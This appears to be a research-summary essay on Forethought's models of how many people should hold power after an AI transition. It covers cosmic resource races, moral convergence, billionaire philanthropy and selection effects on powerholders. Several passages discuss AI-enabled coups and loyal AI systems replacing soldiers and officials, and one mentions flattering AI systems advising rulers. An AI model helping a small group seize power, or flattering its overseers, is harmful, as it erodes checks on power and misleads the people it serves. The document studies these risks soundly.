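A race for space could waste resources even if nobody wanted to destroy anything. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) models interstellar colonists who settle around a star, grow, and launch "seeds" towards stars farther out. He argues that without enforceable property rights in unsettled places, only those who keep up the greatest sustainable average speed will stay near the front. He uses this selection effect to predict how colonists at the frontier will behave while assuming little about their technology. Even if most colonists would rather stay and enjoy their resources, those at the front will be those who spend theirs on moving faster.

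A standard economic model of contests suggests how the waste might grow with the number of racers. Suppose *n* racers compete for territory worth 1, and each gets a share equal to its share of total spending. If the others spend C in total, a racer who spends *c* gets *c*/(*c* + C) − *c*. When all of them choose the best amount for themselves, each spends (*n* − 1)/*n*², and together they burn

(*n* − 1)/*n*

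of what the territory is worth. Two racers burn half of it, ten burn 90% and a thousand burn 99.9%. They would all do better to divide the territory equally and burn nothing. Most of them would have reason to sign such an agreement, but it wouldn't tempt people who value rapid expansion for its own sake. Forethought calls these people locusts and counts them among the possible destroyers.

In the contest model, spending more always wins more territory. This may be false in space. *Relativistic Colonization*, a forum post, reports an argument by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that a single solar system has enough energy and material to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. If so, settlers wouldn't need to use up each galaxy's resources to reach the next.

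Extra speed also brings rapidly diminishing returns. Ignoring the expansion of space, a probe travelling a billion light years at 99% of the speed of light arrives about ten million years after a light signal. At 99.9% it arrives one million years after, and at 99.99% a hundred thousand. Each step requires more than three times as much energy as the one before and saves a tenth as much time. Racers might still spend the extra energy for a tiny lead if whoever arrived first got the whole galaxy.

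*Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, asks whether even very aggressive settlers would leave significant resources unused. It notes that Hanson's colonists make short hops over many generations, which gives selection time to act. Long-range settlement takes few generations and limited resources. But the existing model of it wasn't optimised for speed, so competition might lead settlers to a more wasteful strategy.

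Forethought's auction rules out a race by assumption, because buyers own distant galaxies before anyone reaches them. The property rights that make trade possible would also remove the reason to hurry, if someone could enforce them against anyone who tried to seize galaxies quickly. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, likewise thinks our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. If they start racing before they agree on who owns what, having many powerholders could be a disadvantage.

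### What would settle the matter

Better physics could answer part of the question. If engineers could show that a small fraction of one star's energy is enough for nearly all the useful speed, races would waste little, no matter how many people took part. Physicists might also establish whether any single act could destroy a galaxy or more. If none could, Forethought's destroyers would be no worse than rivals who waste resources.

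Threats are harder to study because researchers would need to know how often people who can make binding commitments use them for extortion, how often their victims refuse, and whether a law against it would survive among parties who could profit from breaking it. Bargaining experiments could provide some evidence, but laboratory stakes are too low to show much about how people would divide galaxies. A reliable way to inspect probes and commitments before anyone left the solar system would reduce the danger from threats, destroyers and races. How reliable the inspections would need to be depends on how much bads count relative to goods, which no experiment can measure.

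## Who would hold power and what they would want

In the auction model, a thousand powerholders are more than enough if one person in ten would put the distant galaxies to good use, but far too few if only one in a million would. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. That depends on how people's values would change with reflection and great wealth, and the people who gain power may have atypical values to begin with.

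### Whether reflection would bring people together

Forethought uses the term "widespread, accurate and motivational convergence" for the case where nearly everyone would reach the correct values on reflection and act on them. In that case, the shape of the value curve would hardly matter, because almost any ruler would end up with good values. Even a global dictatorship would have a good chance of producing a mostly-great future. A surprising number of people who read drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* held this view.

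Even a moderate chance of convergence makes the proportional loss from a bottleneck much smaller. Suppose there is a 50% chance that everyone converges, and that otherwise one person in a hundred has good values and the square-root curve applies. A single ruler then has an expected value of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505, and a very large group has 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.55. The bottleneck lowers expected value by 8%, compared with 90% if convergence were impossible. The absolute loss only halves, from 0.09 to 0.045.

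There are some reasons to expect people's values to converge. People with very different worldviews already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, and many of their disagreements are about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and faulty reasoning. Views on slavery, civil rights and the status of women have also moved in one direction over the past few centuries, and most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies.

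Forethought finds these reasons weak. Health and wealth are useful for almost any goal, so people can agree on wanting them while having very different ultimate goals. People also benefit from agreeing, or appearing to agree, with those around them. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under heavy pressure from the US government, announced a divine revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

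Past moral change may also have had causes that won't last, such as an industrial economy that rewarded liberal societies, or trade that rewarded conformity. Much of that change came from people protesting their own mistreatment. Chickens can't protest, and designers could create digital minds that never complain. The trend itself is also uncertain. A 2024 study by Jackson and Medvedev, which Forethought cites but hasn't vetted, found that the gap between Western countries and the rest of the world on matters such as divorce and homosexuality grew over forty years.

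People have also barely begun to reflect, so their views may be close together now only because they have had little time to move apart. Forethought models reflection as Brownian motion, a random walk made up of tiny independent steps. Everyone's view starts at the same point on a plane, and its expected distance from that point grows with the square root of time. The expected distance between two people's views is √2 times as large, because both views move independently. A hundred times as much reflection therefore puts their views ten times as far apart on average. The choice of a plane is arbitrary, but the square-root rule holds in any number of dimensions.

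This model leaves out any pull towards a correct view, so it illustrates divergence but isn't evidence for it. If good arguments pulled every view back towards the same point, and pulled harder the farther a view had moved from it, the views would still wander, but the distances between them would eventually stop growing.

Staying close might not be enough, however, if only a very specific view leads to a near-best future. Suppose people's views end up normally distributed around the correct one, and a view is close enough only if it lies within a tenth of a standard deviation of it. If views vary along two dimensions, about one in 200 is close enough, but with ten dimensions, fewer than three in a hundred trillion are. Ethics seems to have many such dimensions, including how to weigh different goods against each other, how much to trust intuitions over simple theories, and how far to let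 reflection change your starting views.

The prospects also depend on whether moral realism is true. If it is, there is a correct moral view that everyone could aim for, but it may strike most people as alien. Some philosophers think that believing an act is wrong necessarily gives you some motivation to avoid it. If they are right, people may choose not to learn moral truths that would require them to give something up. If they are wrong, people may learn those truths without being moved to act on them.

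If moral realism is false, the values each person would reach on reflection will probably be closer to what she already wants, but there is little reason to expect different people to reach the same ones. She might hope that she and people like her will come to want each other's wishes fulfilled. Forethought compares this hope to a six-year-old's confidence that she and a classmate will be best friends forever.

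Many people wouldn't act on the conclusions they would reach through reflection. You might suspect that after long reflection you could no longer justify favouring your partner over a stranger, and still buy your partner a birthday present. An argument that would persuade you after a million years of thought also may not persuade you now. Forethought compares this to trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

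Universal convergence therefore looks unlikely, though we know very little about what minds far more capable than ours would find persuasive. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse listed several views on which someone could be content to let others shape the future. For example, someone might want whatever is ultimately valuable and trust other people to find it through reflection. He thought such views were weaker than they first appear, but "not totally doomed".

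A partial test of convergence would be to have AI systems with very different training reflect separately on moral questions that their training didn't cover. If they kept reaching different answers, convergence would look less likely. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because such systems mostly learn from the same human writing.

### What the rich do with their money

The theoretical case for linear preferences is that great wealth will satisfy most ordinary wants and leave people to spend on whatever they never tire of. If that spending usually went to altruism, the richest people alive might already give away a large part of their income. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about 6% of their income. This compares about $50 billion of annual giving with $800 billion of annual income, assuming a 5% real return on $16 trillion of wealth.

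Other figures support the estimate. Altrata's *Billionaire Census 2026* (2026) counts 3,795 billionaires in 2025, with a combined wealth of $15.1 trillion. Their giving is harder to measure. Elliott, summarising an earlier Altrata report, writes that people worth at least $30 million gave $190 billion in 2022, and that billionaires accounted for 8% of all individual giving. According to Nonprofit Quarterly's *More from Fewer*, the $190 billion was about 38% of all giving. That must mean all giving by individuals, because Elliott's total including institutions is $810 billion. Individuals therefore gave about $500 billion, of which billionaires gave about $40 billion. If billionaires earn a 5% return on their 2025 wealth, giving $40–50 billion is 5% to 7% of their income.

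A separate count for the United States gives a similar figure. Fortune (2025) reports that American billionaires publicly gave or pledged about $185 billion over a decade and hold $5.7 trillion. That is $18.5 billion a year, or 6.5% of what they would earn each year from a 5% return on their present wealth. That share may be too low, because they had less wealth for most of the decade, or too high, because they may not have paid all their pledges.

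The definition of income makes a bigger difference. Altrata found that billionaires' total wealth grew by 12.8% in 2025, or about $1.7 trillion, and $50 billion is 3% of that. But billionaires probably reinvest most of their income, so Forethought guesses that giving makes up 20% to 50% of what they spend.

The value curve depends on why they save the rest. One billionaire may keep reinvesting because he has run out of things to buy, and another because he wants unlimited wealth and control. In the auction model the first is an easygoer and the second is a rival, but their accounts could look identical today. Some of the savings will go to charity when their owners die. In the United States, charitable bequests grew by almost 17% after inflation in 2025, while other giving by individuals grew by 1.4%, according to Fortune (2026).

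Donors also vary widely around the average. The Independent's *Top 50 US philanthropists donated $22.4 billion in 2025* (2026) shows that about half of that sum came from Michael Bloomberg, Bill Gates and a bequest from Paul Allen. In a Forbes ranking reprinted by Graphic Online, 40% of the richest Americans had given away less than 1% of their fortunes, while Warren Buffett had given $64.8 billion. The rich seem to include a few committed donors and many indifferent people, rather than all giving 6%. If powerholders vary this much, a small group of them could easily include none of the generous ones.

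Among less wealthy people, the share of income given away doesn't clearly rise with income either. A survey of more than 50,000 people in 101 countries found that people in low-income countries give 1.45% of their income, about twice the share in high-income countries (Hilborn Charity eNews, *People in Wealthy Countries Donate Significantly Less than Low-Income Countries*). In Britain, donors who earn over £523,000 typically give £167 a month, less than 0.4% of their income (Civil Society, *UK’s top 1% of earners donate £52 a month to charities*).

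In the United States, affluent households give more money than average, though not necessarily a larger share of their income or wealth. InvestmentNews' *Affluent Americans are leading the way in philanthropy, finds BofA study* (2025) reports average gifts of over $33,000 among households with at least $1 million in net worth or $200,000 in income, more than ten times the average for all households. EconoFact warns that there is little reliable evidence that the well-off are less generous, because the answer depends on the measure and the data. For instance, retired people with large savings but little taxable income can be counted as poor, which makes the poor look more generous than they are.

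None of these studies suggests that giving approaches 100% of income as people get richer. But the richest donors today are poor compared with someone who owns a galaxy, and they can't yet pay a charity to fill one with flourishing people. A more informative test would offer people enforceable contracts that commit most of any future cosmic wealth to a cause. Signing would cost them little now, so even people with weak altruistic preferences might do it, but so might people who want to look generous.

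### How common good values might be

To be a bodhisattva, a person has to meet three conditions. Forethought guesses a range for each and multiplies them.

| Condition | Low guess | High guess | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong commitment to doing the most good with most of her resources | 0.1% | 50% | 500 |
| The right way of reflecting, given that commitment | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| The right starting intuitions, given both of the above | 1% | 100% | 100 |
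| All three | 1 in a million | 1 in 4 | 250,000 |

Forethought calls this very rough and cites no data for its ranges. For commitment, the closest evidence comes from the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. Fortune reported in 2025 that only nine of its 256 signers had followed through, or 3.5% of a group that had volunteered. This makes 50% look far too high for people as they are now. But many signers are still alive and may yet keep the promise, and giving away most of your resources would be easier if you still had a galaxy left.

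There is even less evidence about the right way of reflecting, since philosophers disagree about what it is. An anti-realist would have to estimate how many people reflect much as she would. The range for starting intuitions is mostly the dispute about convergence in numerical form. A guess of 100% means that everyone who is committed and reflects well reaches the correct values whatever her starting intuitions, and a guess of 1% means that most such people fail to reach them because of where they started.

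The extremes require every guess to be at the same end of its range. If the three factors are instead independent, and every order of magnitude within each range is equally likely, the median rate is one bodhisattva in 2,000 people, with about a two-thirds chance that the true rate is between one in 200 and one in 20,000. The average rate is much higher, about one in 230, because high rates raise the average far more than low rates reduce it. If the curve is linear, only the average matters, but someone choosing a group large enough to include a bodhisattva should also consider the pessimistic cases.

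The rate of rivals is just as uncertain. Forethought thinks it could be fairly close to the rate of bodhisattvas, meaning within one to three orders of magnitude, because rivals also care about distant galaxies and have a use for vast resources. With enough powerholders, the auction model gives an expected value of 50% if bodhisattvas and rivals are each one in 2,000, 9% if rivals are ten times as common as bodhisattvas, and 1% if they are a hundred times as common.

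Forethought guesses that altruists are ten times as common among people with linear preferences as among people in general. This reflects the fact that hardly anyone today cares about resources on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. Reflection and wealth could erode this advantage by giving many other people linear preferences too. Even if the advantage lasts, nearly a tenth of all people could be rivals, and at about that level a few bodhisattvas stop adding much.

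Surveys could ask people to choose between a small claim near Earth and a much larger one far away. Most respondents would never have thought about it, so their answers might be weak evidence of what they would want after long reflection. But if even a third insisted on the larger claim for a private project, the assumption that rivals are rare would be hard to defend.

### Routes to power and the people who take them

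These rates describe humanity as a whole, and the people who hold power after a bottleneck might not be representative. Power is still fairly widely spread today. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that over two billion people live in electoral democracies and that no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP. A 2026 LessWrong post with the same title describes how AI could change this. Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers, who can refuse orders, and officials, who can stall. Loyal AI systems could replace both. Automation could also shift income from workers to the much smaller number of people who own most capital. A developer whose AI sped up its own research might gain a decisive lead.

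Forethought is especially concerned about AI-enabled coups, in which a small group in an AI company, a government or both uses AI to seize power permanently. Power could also pass to the citizens or rulers of one dominant country. And it might become concentrated without a coup. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi presents, the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar warns that an elite with vast AI workforces could get around checks and balances that evolved to work at human speed.

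These routes favour different people. If one country came to dominate and remained a democracy, its voters would have roughly ordinary values. A coup favours people willing to break the law and betray colleagues.

Forethought expects many routes to concentrated power to have bad selection effects, but it doesn't estimate their size. A ruthless ruler could still want a good future for everyone. But even a slight bias against people with good values can compound. If they were 10% less likely than others to pass each of ten stages on the way to power, they would be about a third as likely to reach the top.

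If people with good values are *k* times less likely than others to gain power, their expected share among powerholders falls from *p* to

*p*/(*p* + *k*(1 − *p*)).

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 10, the probability that a single ruler has good values is about 0.1%. The expected value of rule by one person then falls from 0.010 to 0.001, whatever the shape of the curve between its endpoints. Selection can't affect a group that includes everyone, so universal power-sharing would still achieve 0.100 on the square-root curve. On these assumptions, universal power-sharing has a hundred times the expected value of a single ruler, with variance and selection each accounting for a factor of ten.

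Selection for ambition needn't be bad. Bodhisattvas can use unlimited resources, so they have as much reason to seek power as rivals do, and easygoers have much less. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, and that ambition makes both a hundred times as common among powerholders. The auction model still levels off at 50%, but it gets close with about 230 powerholders instead of 23,000. If only rivals become a hundred times as common, it levels off at 1%. So the important question is whether ambitious people are less altruistic than other people who want a great deal. Researchers could test this by measuring people's values before they compete for office and comparing the winners with people chosen for office by lot.

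### When powerholders resemble one another

Even without any selection for bad values, people who seize power together probably resemble one another. Let ρ be the correlation between any two powerholders' values, beyond what two random people would share. The variance of the good share is then

Var(S) = *p*(1 − *p*)/*N* × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ].

The extra term comes from the pairs, since each person now tends to vary together with the *N* − 1 others. A group of *N* similar people therefore has the same variance as an independent group of

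*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

people, which is its effective size.

| Powerholders | Effective size if ρ = 0.001 | Effective size if ρ = 0.01 | Effective size if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 100 | 10 |

The effective size of a group never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between any two members in whether they have good values. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand people count as about ten independent people, and so do a million. If one person in a hundred has good values and the correlation is 0.1, finding one good powerholder raises the chance that any other is good from 1% to 10.9%. A correlation that high seems possible among colleagues who chose one another for their loyalty or beliefs.

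Effective size describes only the variance, so it can exaggerate the loss in value. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a thousand people all share the values of one random person, and a 90% chance that their values are independent. The correlation is 0.1 and the effective size is about ten. On the square-root curve, the group's expected value is 0.1 × 0.010 + 0.9 × 0.099 = 0.090, nearly three times the 0.031 for ten independent people. Similarity lowers the expected value more if it always reduces the number of distinct views in the group than if it only occasionally makes everyone's views the same.

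Forethought's models assume that powerholders differ from one another as much as randomly chosen living humans do, which Forethought considers a major limitation. It expects the problem to be worst for small groups, such as employees of one AI company who carry out a coup together, and less serious if power passes to owners of capital. Surveys of moral attitudes within companies, governments and wealthy elites could give a rough estimate of ρ, at least for people's values before reflection.

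### Flattery and argument among equals

Powerholders may also influence one another's values. Forethought worries that a lone dictator would hear only from people who depended on him and didn't dare to argue for different values. A small group from one administration might have much the same problem. People with independent power can disagree more safely, so several powerholders with different ideologies might reflect better than one. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come with the increase from one powerholder to tens or hundreds, or from one uniform group to several.

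This benefit depends on powerholders spending time with one another. If each retreats to his own friends and flattering AI systems, a hundred rulers could be as isolated as one. A dictator could also ask his AI systems for their strongest arguments against his views. But he could ignore or replace the systems when he disliked their answers, which he couldn't do to an equal.

A larger group might also include people who champion rare values. If most people overlooked some important moral good, a powerholder who cared about it could use AI systems to develop the case for it and persuade the others. People without power might lack the computing resources to do this, or might not want to offend those they depend on. Forethought thinks a powerholder it calls a "superreflector" could champion rare values more thoroughly, by having AI systems build the best case for every known human value system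 and invent millions more. It guesses that between one person in ten and one in 10,000 would do this. If the rate is one in a thousand, a group of ten has a 1% chance of including a superreflector, and a group of 10,000 almost certainly includes one.

Contact among equals could also do harm. Forethought notes elsewhere that some ideas may spread because they are catchy rather than true, and that a person might adopt one merely by considering it. Argument would then make the powerholders more alike without making them wiser, and a large group would in effect be a small one. The value of argument therefore depends on whether good reasons usually spread faster than bad ones.

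People may find it easier to agree on how to reflect before any of them has done much of it. Nobody yet knows what they would want after long reflection, so people might now accept a fair and open process that they would reject once they knew where it led.

### From ten thousand to a million powerholders

Forethought concludes that the best number of powerholders is between about 10,000 and a million, or between one in 800,000 and one in 8,000 people worldwide. The range comes from several separate guesses.

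| Reason to change the number of powerholders | Where Forethought expects the gains to end |
|---|---|
| A better chance of including a bodhisattva | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Enough people to fund shared goods | about 1 million |
| Challenge from equals | 10 to 100 |
| Champions for rare values | about 10,000 |
| Bodhisattvas, once the model includes destroyers | about 10,000 |

Forethought's overall best guess is that the ideal number of people holding power is higher than this range, and it doesn't recommend limiting power to a million people. Its estimate leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power, the illegitimate ways people often gain it, and the bad selection effects of many of those routes. The estimate also assumes a linear moral view and depends on whether large groups can coordinate and whether one person could destroy everything. Forethought warns that the numbers are very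 sensitive to guesses such as the rate of bodhisattvas.

The estimate is more useful for comparing bottlenecks of different sizes. When gains are logarithmic, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders adds the same amount, so moving from one person to ten is worth as much as moving from 100,000 to a million. On Forethought's model of shared goods, in which gains stop at a million people, a group of 10,000 loses a third of the maximum gain and a group of ten loses five sixths.

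The difference is even larger for the chance of including a bodhisattva. At the median rate of one in 2,000, ten random people have a 0.5% chance of including at least one. A random group of 3,795 people, the number of billionaires Altrata counts, has an 85% chance. Billionaires are not a random group, but ten people who carried out a coup together would probably be even more alike. This is why Forethought considers it particularly important to prevent AI-enabled coups by small groups, compared with more diffuse concentrations of power such as rising wealth inequality.

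That ranking is based on how much value would be lost if each outcome happened, not on how likely each one is. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a coup by ten people and a 20% chance that growing inequality leaves 10,000 people with all the power. Using the losses for shared goods, the coup lowers expected value by about 1.7% of the maximum and inequality by about 6.7%. The coup would have to be at least 8% likely to be the greater concern. Likeness and selection are probably both worse in a coup, which would lower that threshold. Extreme inequality might also develop gradually enough for people to notice and reverse it, while the members of a successful coup would try to make sure nobody could remove them.
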